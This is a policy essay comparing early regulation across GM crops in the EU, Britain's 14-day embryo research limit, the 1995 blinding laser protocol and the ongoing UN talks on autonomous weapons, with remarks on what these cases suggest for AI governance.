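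The benefits Europe gave up are harder to estimate. Klümper and Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies from around the world and found that modified crops had raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent, while cutting pesticide use by 37 per cent. The gains were larger in developing countries, so European farmers would probably have gained less. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* reports a claim by American industry groups that the halt had cost US exporters about $300 million a year. These groups had an interest in a high number, and farmers elsewhere presumably picked up some of the lost sales.

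The 1990 directive looks reasonable given what people knew then. They had little field experience, and a mistake might have been permanent. Refusing nearly every crop two or three decades later is much harder to defend on safety grounds.

### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle is incoherent. It forbids any action that might do serious harm until someone proves the action safe. But inaction might do serious harm too, so the principle forbids both acting and not acting.

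Bt maize might harm butterflies. If farmers don't grow it, some will spray insecticide instead, which might harm other insects and the farmers themselves. Nobody can prove either course completely safe. Sunstein thought the precautionary principle seems to give an answer only because people attend to some risks and ignore others. People notice a new and unnatural danger more readily than a benefit they never received. They overlook the victims of slow drug approval for much the same reason.

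One reply is to apply the precautionary principle only to catastrophic or irreversible harm, and Sunstein accepts a version of this. It removes much of the paradox, because in most choices at most one option risks catastrophe. Europe was well fed without modified crops, so waiting was unlikely to be catastrophic there. A poor country short of food might face serious danger whether it approved the crops or waited, and its government would have to compare the probabilities.

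This limited principle supports the 1990 directive fairly well but does little to support the later refusals. How far a crop might spread depends on the plant. Oilseed rape has wild relatives in Europe that it can breed with, while maize has very few and survives poorly without farmers. A law aimed at irreversible harm would have been much stricter about oilseed rape than about maize.

Another reply is that the principle only determines who has to produce the evidence. A seed company knows its crop best and will profit from it, so it should pay for the studies, and the crop stays off the market until it does. This also avoids Sunstein's paradox, because the rule is a default that evidence can overturn.

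But placing the burden of proof on companies works only if some amount of evidence can meet it. A country that objected to a crop at the first stage had to give reasons, but in the final vote governments did not have to say what further evidence would change their minds. A company could therefore satisfy the scientists and still wait for years. A burden of proof that nobody can meet is in effect a ban, and Sunstein's objection fully applies to it. I put most of the blame on the voting procedure, since the FDA places a similar burden on drug companies and regularly approves their drugs.

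### Gene editing and the law of 2026

The 2001 directive exempted older techniques with a long safety record. For decades, for example, plant breeders had exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then kept the useful plants. Gene editing later let them make similar changes at a chosen place in the DNA, but in July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover the newer methods. A plant with a single deliberate mutation therefore had to go through the full approval procedure before it could be sold, even though a plant with many random mutations did not.

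A European Commission study concluded in 2021 that the law was unfit for gene-edited plants. The law was also hard to enforce, because a laboratory often cannot tell an edited plant from one that mutated naturally. The Commission now says that "scientific advances outpaced the existing framework", so a law that began ahead of its technology still ran into the pacing problem.

The EU adopted a new law on June 17, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants that breeders make by editing their DNA or by adding DNA from species they could have crossed anyway. It sorts them into two categories:

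| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those that could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding | All the others |
| Before release | An authority checks that the plant qualifies | Full risk assessment and authorisation |
| Labelling | Seed bags only | Full labelling and tracing |
| National bans on growing | No special right to ban | Allowed |

The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that a plant cannot be in category 1 if breeders edited it to survive weedkillers or to make a known insecticide. Lawmakers were partly responding to the resistant weeds, which they acknowledged can appear whatever the breeding technique. The harm came from the trait and how farmers used it, which supports the American view that the product matters more than the method. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes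 the new regime as a shift to regulating edited plants by their final genetic make-up, which is close to the approach the United States chose forty years earlier.

Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. One concern was that companies can still patent edited plants. The law mostly addresses this through transparency rules and a voluntary code of conduct on licensing.

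The law came into force on July 16, 2026 but will not apply until July 17, 2028, ten years after the court ruling. Edited plants remain under the old rules until then. The Commission still has to decide how authorities will check that a plant belongs in category 1. Crops such as MON810, which carry genes from unrelated species, stay under the old rules indefinitely. Lawmakers saw "no indication" that those rules needed adapting.

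### Why the rule was slow to change

American officials began relaxing the recombinant DNA guidelines within three years. Europe took more than three decades to make a comparable change for crops, and the change covered only some of them.

The 2001 directive included ways to learn from experience. Authorities could propose simpler procedures for well-understood organisms, and the Commission had to report every three years on how the law was working. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends such periodic review as the normal approach to new technologies. The European case suggests that a review achieves little unless somebody has the power and the will to act on it. The NIH could change its guidelines after a public notice and a meeting, whereas changing the European law took a Commission proposal and the agreement of Parliament and the member states.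 Even the simpler procedures needed approval from a committee of governments that disagreed about the crops.

The law also set expiry dates for approvals but not for the requirement to obtain one. Companies therefore had to defend their crops at least once every ten years to keep them approved, but nobody had to defend the requirement itself.

Politics mattered at least as much. The biologists who worked under the NIH guidelines wanted looser rules, and officials trusted their judgement. Insect-resistant maize mainly benefits seed companies and farmers, and European shoppers saw little benefit to themselves. Organic growers and some food companies had built their businesses on avoiding modified crops. Even the 2026 law bans edited plants of both categories from organic farming. Regulations seem to become hard to change once people depend on them, as Collingridge warned about technologies.

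Strict rules also limited the evidence that might have led Europe to relax them. Step-by-step release is supposed to build experience, but Europe grew only one genetically modified crop, in two countries, so it learned little about how other crops would behave in European conditions. Officials had to rely on results from abroad, which opponents could dismiss as irrelevant to European farms.

The definition also caused trouble because it covered a technique, and techniques change quickly. Regulating the technique was sensible in 1990, when lawmakers could not yet tell which products would be dangerous. But a law that identifies dangerous AI models by the computing power used to train them could become outdated in the same way, if developers find how to get the same abilities with less.

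An early law could instead expire unless legislators renew it. European governments would then have had to justify the approval system against the evidence every ten years or so. But if the danger is real, a deadlocked legislature would let the protection lapse.

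## Human embryo research in Britain: a limit set before it could be reached

In July 1978 Louise Brown was the first child born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory dish and place the embryo in the womb. IVF also let scientists study living human embryos outside the body, including embryos that nobody intended to place in a womb.

In 1990, twelve years after Brown's birth, Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which set rules for IVF clinics. The Act also made it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days, which no laboratory came close to doing until 2016. In the ordering above, the clinic rules belong at position 3, after deployment but before serious harm, and the 14-day limit belongs at position 1, before the capability existed.

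### The Warnock committee

In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to consider "recent and potential developments" in the field. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, it took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. Its findings appeared in the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually called the Warnock report.

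The committee saw "real dangers in the law intervening too fast" where the public had not reached a consensus, and thought it could respond only to what it knew or could realistically foresee. Yet it recommended making it a crime to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, which nobody could do at the time. It judged that growing a child entirely outside the womb was too far off to predict, but pointed out that the 14-day limit would prevent this too.

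The committee didn't have to predict harm either, because opponents of embryo research objected to the research itself, which they could judge without knowing its consequences. The limit therefore avoided most of Collingridge's prediction problem. People worry about medicines and crops, by contrast, because of their possible effects, which take evidence to establish. Regulators would face the same difficulty with any technology that is dangerous only because of its effects.

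Three members of the Warnock committee opposed all research on embryos. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but not the creation of embryos for research. Many members of Parliament were more hostile, and in February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned all embryo research. Its opponents delayed it until it ran out of time. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body in the absence of legislation. By April 1990 opinion had shifted, and the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days.

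In a talk reported in *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*, published by the British charity Progress Educational Trust (PET), Warnock said that the six years between her report and the Act had given people time to get used to embryo research. She also thought the proposals got through Parliament only because of the limit. If she was right, the limit helped the scientists it restricted, because the likely alternative was no research at all.

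### Why 14 days

About 14 or 15 days after fertilisation, cells heap up at one end of the flat disc that will form the body, creating what biologists call the primitive streak. Until then an embryo can split into identical twins, and *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* notes that two embryos can merge into one. Some people therefore see the streak as the start of an individual. The embryo has no nervous system at this stage, so it can't feel pain.

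Other limits were possible. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop. The Medical Research Council preferred around day 13, when the embryo has finished embedding itself in the womb. People who thought only pain mattered could accept about 22 days, minus a few for safety. The committee admitted that development is continuous and that no stage stands out biologically, but it wanted a precise limit to reassure the public.

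An American government advisory board had already proposed a 14-day limit in 1979. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* points out that keeping embryos alive in the laboratory was still difficult then, and that 14 days seemed more than enough time to study them.

Warnock wanted a number because a law needs certainty. "Everybody can count up to 14, and everybody can keep a record," she says in PET's *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14-day rule*. She was sure that a limit defined by a stage of development would not have worked. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* uses both a number and a stage. Research must stop when the primitive streak appears, and the Act treats it as having appeared by the end of day 14, even if it has not.

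A scientist who mixes eggs and sperm on 1 March must stop by the end of 14 March, or earlier if the primitive streak appears. If she freezes an embryo at the end of 3 March and thaws it two years later, she has eleven days left, because time in the freezer doesn't count. An inspector can check all this from a laboratory notebook. A general standard, such as a ban on using embryos that have become individuals, would have let every laboratory argue about what the words meant. A lawyer writing in PET's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?* found the prohibition about as fascinating as "a brick wall", which reflects well on its drafting. AI laws that identify powerful models by the computing power used to train them have a similar advantage.

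### Bans, licences and votes in Parliament

The Act combines a few absolute bans with a licensing system. No licence can allow anyone to keep an embryo past the limit or put a human embryo in an animal, and anyone who breaks these bans can be imprisoned for up to ten years. Clinics and scientists need a licence for anything else they do with embryos outside the body. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which began work in 1991, issues these licences. A research licence covers one project for at most three years, and the applicant must show that the work needs human embryos.

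The Warnock committee wanted an authority with a lay chair and many lay members, so that scientists would not regulate themselves. This answers Senator Kennedy's complaint about Asilomar.

Only Parliament can move the limits in the Act, and it can make exceptions, as it did for mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, so the child has DNA from three people.

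In 2008 Parliament barred clinics from implanting embryos with altered DNA, but allowed ministers to make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease if both Houses approved. Both did in February 2015, the Commons by 382 votes to 128. The HFEA licensed the first clinic in 2017 and decides each patient's case separately. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births from the treatment. The process was slow, but Parliament had planned for an exception before the treatment was ready, and elected politicians voted on it openly.

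Regulating cloning went less smoothly. Twelve years before Dolly the sheep was cloned in 1996, the committee had foreseen human cloning, but it expected scientists to replace the nucleus of a fertilised egg. The 1990 Act banned replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, whereas the scientists who cloned Dolly put the new nucleus into an unfertilised egg. In November 2001 a court ruled that the Act didn't cover human embryos made this way, because it defined an embryo by fertilisation. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks, and higher courts later reversed the ruling. Earlier in 2001 Parliament had also widened the permitted purposes of embryo research, which allowed scientists to create "cloned" embryos for stem cells, as the government's draft *Human Tissue and Embryos Bill* recounts.

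IVF grew under these rules. The HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023) reports that the number of IVF patients rose from just over 6,000 in 1991 to nearly 52,000 in 2021, and the birth rate per fresh embryo transferred rose from 8 to 22 per cent. IVF also grew in other countries, so its growth in Britain can't be credited to the rules, but they evidently didn't prevent it.

### Laboratories reach the limit

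For 26 years the 14-day limit hardly restricted scientists, because embryos died in the laboratory after about a week. In 2016 a British team and an American one kept them alive for nearly two weeks. Both teams ended their experiments by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*. The British scientists were obeying the law, and the Americans were following an international norm.

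Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, doubts that the limit was ever a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she argues that it barely restricted scientists when Parliament adopted it, and that they began asking for an extension once it looked likely to restrict them. She is right about the early years, and a ban that restricts little is easy to pass. But since 2016 scientists have been destroying embryos they would like to keep studying, because the law requires it. The limit is now a counterexample to the claim that institutions cannot act early, because it came before the capability, it restricts something scientists want to do, and they obey it.

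The main political advantage of acting early may be that few people stand to lose from a ban. In 1990, nobody had a laboratory, a company or a career that depended on 15-day embryos.

### From 14 days to 28 or 30

Until 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research listed growing embryos beyond 14 days among the experiments scientists should not do. Its revised guidelines that year took this off the list without setting a new limit. *Human embryo research*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that the guidelines recommended public engagement to inform any change in regulation.

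In November 2024 the HFEA proposed letting scientists apply, case by case, to keep embryos for up to 28 days (PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). On December 8, 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, recommended a maximum of 30 days. Under its proposal, the limit would still be a set number of days, but it would vary by project. Each team would have to justify its own limit, and the HFEA would make that limit a condition of the licence. A team that needed to watch an organ form until day 24, for example, would have to stop on day 24.

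The case for a limit of about four weeks rests mainly on the benefits of research, not on what an embryo is at that age. Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, proposes a limit based on scientific need because nobody has found a generally satisfactory one based on development. Scientists can seldom get miscarried or aborted embryos from the first four or five weeks. The Nuffield Council also emphasises benefits, such as fewer miscarriages and a better understanding of how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes. Thirty days is well past the limit of about 22 days that the Warnock committee considered because of concerns about pain, though the committee understood that a working nervous system probably develops considerably later.

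Smajdor objects that the scientists promising these benefits are also those who would gain most from a longer limit, and that their earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. This is a fair warning, but nobody can prove what research will find before doing it. A better test would be what scientists have learned since 2016 from studying the second week of development. Warnock wanted them to study that week thoroughly before asking for more time, and the HFEA acknowledged a similar argument before recommending an extension.

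The limit is still 14 days. Any change is a matter for Parliament, as the HFEA said when it made its recommendation. About 35 years after the Act, PoliticsHome noted that the government had not yet formally responded to the reforms the HFEA proposed in 2023.

### Embryos without fertilisation

Scientists can now grow structures that resemble early embryos from stem cells, without an egg or sperm. In 2023 a team in Israel described one that looked much like an embryo at day 14. Counting days doesn't work for these embryo models, because the legal count starts when someone mixes eggs and sperm, and because a model may skip the earliest stages. The amended *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", which does little to settle whether a model that closely resembles an embryo is one.

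In a June 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics said that stem-cell-based embryo models fall outside Britain's existing regulation. Scientists have had a voluntary code of practice since 2024, but the council doubts that this will be enough if models develop features such as the ability to feel pain. It also opposes treating models as embryos, because a similar legal interpretation has effectively halted the research in Australia. It recommends that Parliament define models separately, ban anyone from implanting one in a person or animal for reproduction, and let regulators try out flexible rules for other uses. The ban would again be in place before anyone can do what it forbids. Scientists are still working out which features of a model should matter morally. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) describes a framework that Naomi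 Moris and colleagues have proposed.

### He Jiankui and the limits of consensus

British law does not apply abroad. In 2016 an American-led team announced a birth after mitochondrial donation. The team had treated the mother in Mexico, where no rule prevented it. The 14-day limit did spread widely, though. According to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, almost every country that expressly permits embryo research uses some version of the limit, often as a guideline.

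Scientists had no such success in preventing gene-edited babies. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create them until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, on embryos that became twin girls. A third gene-edited child was born later. He wanted to make the children resistant to HIV, which their fathers carried, although clinics already had a safe way to keep fathers from passing it on.

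Scientists around the world condemned him, including more than a hundred in China. But several American scientists had known about his plans, and none had publicly warned about them. Biologists had kept to their 1974 pause without enforcement, but it lasted only months and involved a small field. By 2018 thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR, and one person was enough to break the consensus.

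Chinese health ministry rules had forbidden such work since 2003, but the penalties were weak. A court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime in 2021. Britain banned placing embryos with altered DNA in a woman in 2008, four years before scientists showed that CRISPR could cut DNA at chosen sites. A British doctor could still have tried it in secret, but would have needed a clinic that the HFEA licensed and inspected.

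## Blinding laser weapons and autonomous weapons: two attempts at a ban before use

Britain could ban gene-edited babies on its own, but an early ban on a weapon usually needs a treaty, because few governments will give up a weapon that their rivals might keep. Governments have twice attempted such a ban under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which lets its members add agreements called protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 they added a protocol on lasers designed to blind people, before armies had adopted such weapons. Since 2014 they have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, but they have not yet agreed on a protocol.

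### The Red Cross studies a weapon nobody was selling yet

Soldiers already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, but a strong enough beam can also permanently destroy part of the retina from a long way off. Sweden first proposed a ban on using lasers to blind people in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. It tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986 and failed. Doswald-Beck, then a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then began searching military journals for signs that somebody was building them.

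Between 1989 and 1991, the International Committee of the Red Cross held four meetings of experts on blinding laser weapons. Participants in the first discussed whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons in quantity. At the second, specialists studied what laser beams do to the eye. The third brought together surgeons and psychiatrists who had treated war injuries, because governments opposed to a ban argued that a soldier was better off blind than dead. At the last meeting, officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether the law of war already prohibited deliberate blinding, but most wanted a specific rule.

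The argument that blindness is better than death assumes that an army would use lasers instead of bullets, but it could easily use both. Still, many officials found it hard to accept any limit on what one soldier may do to another in battle. Governments without laser programmes mostly didn't care about the issue.

### Two prototypes and a change of mind in Washington

The ICRC got its chance to seek a ban when governments agreed to review the convention in Vienna in 1995. They had called the conference to address landmines, and it could consider a new protocol on another subject only because Sweden kept pressing for it. At a preparatory meeting that January, 25 countries supported a protocol on blinding lasers and only the United States opposed one. The conference was likely to require consensus, so a single opponent could block the protocol.

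Then two weapons came close to production. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a leaflet explaining that it could "injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant". The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to disable enemy optical equipment, but it could permanently blind someone up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck writes that these products helped the campaign for a ban because ministries could no longer believe the weapons were decades away.

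In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in July supporting a ban. On September 1, three weeks before the conference, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and would support negotiations. In the same announcement, he called other lasers "absolutely vital" to the military. On October 5, the day negotiators in Vienna settled the text, the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the rifle-mounted programme.

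### What the protocol forbids and what it allows

The conference adopted the protocol on October 13, 1995. Its main article forbids anyone to use a laser weapon specifically designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer one to anybody else. Most military lasers remain legal:

| Laser | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Weapon designed to blind the naked eye permanently | No use or transfer; making and keeping it are not forbidden |
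| Range-finder that blinds someone by accident | Allowed, if the army takes feasible precautions, including training |
| Laser that disables a camera or other sensor | Allowed, with the same precautions |
| Dazzler designed to overwhelm sight only for a while | Outside the ban |

Even this narrow ban took careful drafting. The Americans thought "specifically designed" covered any weapon that had blinding as one of its functions, but the French delegation took it to mean weapons with no other function. The French reading would have exempted almost every weapon, since a manufacturer could always add a second function. At the ICRC's urging, negotiators wrote the American meaning into the text, which covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

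The protocol excuses blinding that is incidental, which left a loophole for lasers aimed at optical equipment. A laser aimed at a camera doesn't blind the person watching its screen, but one aimed at binoculars blinds the person looking through them and leaves the binoculars undamaged. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call that injury incidental. This seems right, though a government that wanted to keep an anti-optics weapon could argue otherwise.

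Ten countries also wanted to ban production. Four countries objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. The chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. The supporters gave way and asked for a later conference to take up the question again.

### Whether the ban came first, and whether it held

The protocol took effect on July 30, 1998, after twenty countries had accepted it. The ICRC's *Ban on blinding laser weapons now in force* (1998) called it the first ban on a weapon before battlefield deployment since governments outlawed small exploding bullets in 1868.

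That is nearly true. Britain had put a dazzling laser on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War lost his sight after looking through a range-finder and seeing a flash from an Iraqi bunker, and that the ICRC counted him among the first known victims. An ordinary Iraqi range-finder might have done the same damage. The protocol belongs at position 2 in the ordering above, after the capability but before deployment, though a few people may already have been hurt.

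Countries appear to have complied with the protocol, though nobody inspects them. The American programme ended at once, and by 1996 Norinco seemed to have withdrawn its laser from sale. More than a hundred countries have since joined, including the United States in 2009, and no army has openly fielded a weapon made to blind. The protocol does not ban possession, however, so a country could have kept blinding lasers in storage without breaking it. Other lasers have also caused disputes. In 2018 the Pentagon complained that a beam from near China's base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen, which China denied. Armies have also bought dazzlers, which are meant to impair vision temporarily but can blind at shorter distances.

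### Why governments agreed

Blinding lasers may have been easier to ban because their military value was modest. A rifle already stops an enemy soldier, and the laser needs a clear line of sight to his eyes. Still, the American army had developed and tested its version and was about to buy it, so somebody thought it useful. The ban was therefore a real restriction, though the Pentagon gave up fairly little by accepting it.

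Permitting other military lasers probably mattered more. American and British delegates spent much of the conference making sure that a soldier using a laser range-finder could not be charged with a war crime, and Perry used more of his announcement to defend lasers than to renounce them. Once the text protected the lasers armies depended on, the ban covered little that they wanted to keep.

Campaigners relied on the horror of blindness. One ICRC brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. But horror can't have been enough to secure the ban, because landmines were maiming civilians in large numbers and talks on restricting them broke down at the same conference. Armies already owned millions of mines and had plans that relied on them, whereas they had almost no blinding lasers. Mines are also more useful, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits Collingridge's view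 that control gets harder once people depend on a technology.

The timing was also lucky. In 1986 governments ignored the problem because the weapons seemed imaginary. The prototypes frightened governments before many of them owned the weapons and had a reason to defend them. A few years after 1995, some armies would probably have had the lasers in service. The Acronym Institute reproduces an ICRC statement that they had been on the verge of large-scale production.

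### Autonomous weapons reach the same convention

Members of the convention held their first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. At the time, many people who were worried about AI doubted that any institution would act before the technology was in use, but the convention had already banned blinding laser weapons before they were in use.

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter from AI researchers on autonomous weapons. The signatories expected such weapons to be feasible within years rather than decades. They argued that the weapons, unlike nuclear ones, would need no rare materials, so if one military power developed them, others would follow and the weapons would end up on the black market. They called for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, citing physicists' support for the blinding laser treaty as a precedent.

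Some existing weapons already fitted parts of the description. Israel's Harpy, a drone from around 1990, circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it without a human approving the strike. Guns that defend warships can fire at incoming missiles automatically. The talks therefore began after the first autonomous weapons but before the AI weapons that worried the researchers. The Pentagon had already issued a directive in 2012 requiring human judgement over the use of force and a senior review of many autonomous weapons before it developed or fielded them. The directive is an ex ante rule, but it binds only one military, which can rewrite it.

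The diplomacy was slow. The members set up a formal group of government experts in December 2016, as recorded in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). In 2023 they told the group to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025), leaving open whether it would be legally binding. The Dutch chair produced a draft and kept revising it. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries considered the draft good enough to start negotiations by September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later.

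Meanwhile the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, voted repeatedly for action, though its resolutions aren't binding. The United States supported the first, in December 2023, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. On October 29, 2026, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the convention's members to start negotiating "an instrument". This time the United States voted no, as did Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

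In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. He wanted it to ban weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the law of war, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons. The UN and the Red Cross appealed again for rules in August 2026 (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

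### Who wants a treaty

In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots gives its own count of supporters in November 2026. That is far fewer than the 163 votes for the resolution, partly because the "instrument" in the resolution could be voluntary. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the supporting states. Supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

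Russia says those laws already cover autonomous weapons and that any talks must also respect countries' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. American officials have argued in the past that more precise weapons could spare civilians. That may be true of some weapons, but a treaty could allow those and ban others. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents.

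China has said since 2018 that it supports banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But the definition it offered that year covered only weapons that nobody can switch off once launched, that kill indiscriminately and that learn beyond what their makers expected. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so China could accept this ban and still build nearly any other autonomous weapon.

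### The night of November 20, 2026

The members met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what the expert group should do next. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed thirty days of negotiation over two years, ending with a draft protocol in 2028. Most countries supported a similar plan, but Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, which disrupted the rest of the conference.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes to the text during the last night. Supporters of a treaty first accepted an agreement with both binding and non-binding parts, on the presumption that it would be a protocol, and then dropped that presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft still required the experts to "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past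 three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 writing a text by consensus, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The outcome missed Guterres' deadline (Mills, 2026, *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*).

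A similar gap between announcement and substance had appeared two months earlier. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported that the Netherlands welcomed a "significant breakthrough" when 128 countries agreed on a document in September. Løvold calls the same document heavily watered down. Both can be accurate, because the easiest way to reach agreement under a consensus rule is to remove whatever someone objects to.

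### What armies did in the meantime

A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had in 2020 used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not say whether a drone had chosen and killed anyone by itself. By November 2026, Reuters was reporting growing alarm over the use of lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

It is unclear how often a machine decides what to strike, because the term "autonomous weapon" is used for several different practices. In Ukraine, for example, an operator may pick out a vehicle on a screen and let the drone steer itself for the last few hundred metres, where jamming would cut the radio link. A person has still selected the target. A drone sent to search an area and strike whatever its software recognises as a tank is fully autonomous. In a third practice, AI only suggests targets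 to an officer, although an officer who approves each suggestion within seconds may not be exercising much control. Outsiders seldom learn which of these happened. The first two can use the same aircraft, so switching between them may take little more than new software.

### What the United States and China said about human control

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, while the diplomats were in Geneva. In an interview the next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), republished from Reuters, quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

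One of these promises would rule out a drone that picks its own targets, while the other would allow it as long as a general had ordered the offensive in which it flew. People already decide when to launch major operations, so the weaker promise would change almost nothing today, though it could matter later if governments were tempted to let AI decide whether to go to war. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower statement that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

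According to China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". A Voice of America report that November said that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Trump also rejected global AI regulation on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and two days later his diplomats helped keep a treaty mandate out of the Geneva text. The understanding is best seen as a statement of intent, because it has no legal force and has not required any army to change anything.

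### Why lasers were easier

The consensus rule gave Russia a veto in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and it gets most of the blame for the lack of a ban. But the 1995 Vienna talks on blinding lasers probably needed consensus too, and there the United States was the country blocking a ban. Unlike Russia, it changed its mind. When a treaty requires consensus, its chances depend on how much the most reluctant country would lose by agreeing.

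Armies that gave up blinding lasers kept their rifles and all their other lasers, but an army that gives up autonomy loses drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio links and that it can operate in larger numbers than it has pilots for. No legal substitute fully replaces them. War has also made that advantage much clearer than it was in 2014, and countries that have seen it firsthand are unlikely to disregard it in negotiations.

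Negotiators could define a blinding laser by what its designers intended it to do, though they still argued over one adverb in the definition. Autonomous weapons are harder to define because autonomy comes in degrees and appears in many kinds of weapon. A definition as narrow as China's would cover no weapons, but a broad one would cover missile defences that navies have relied on for decades.

Verification is also harder for autonomous weapons. The laser protocol has no inspectors, but an army that used blinding lasers widely would leave hundreds of soldiers with burned retinas, which eye doctors could recognise. A tank destroyed by an autonomous drone looks the same as one destroyed by a remotely piloted drone. To tell the difference, investigators would need the drone's records, which its owner controls and could alter.

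Countries that want a treaty can write one outside the convention. They did so for landmines in 1997, after the convention had produced only weak limits, and most countries joined. The largest military powers stayed out, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have the same weakness if the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out, although it might discourage companies and smaller armies.

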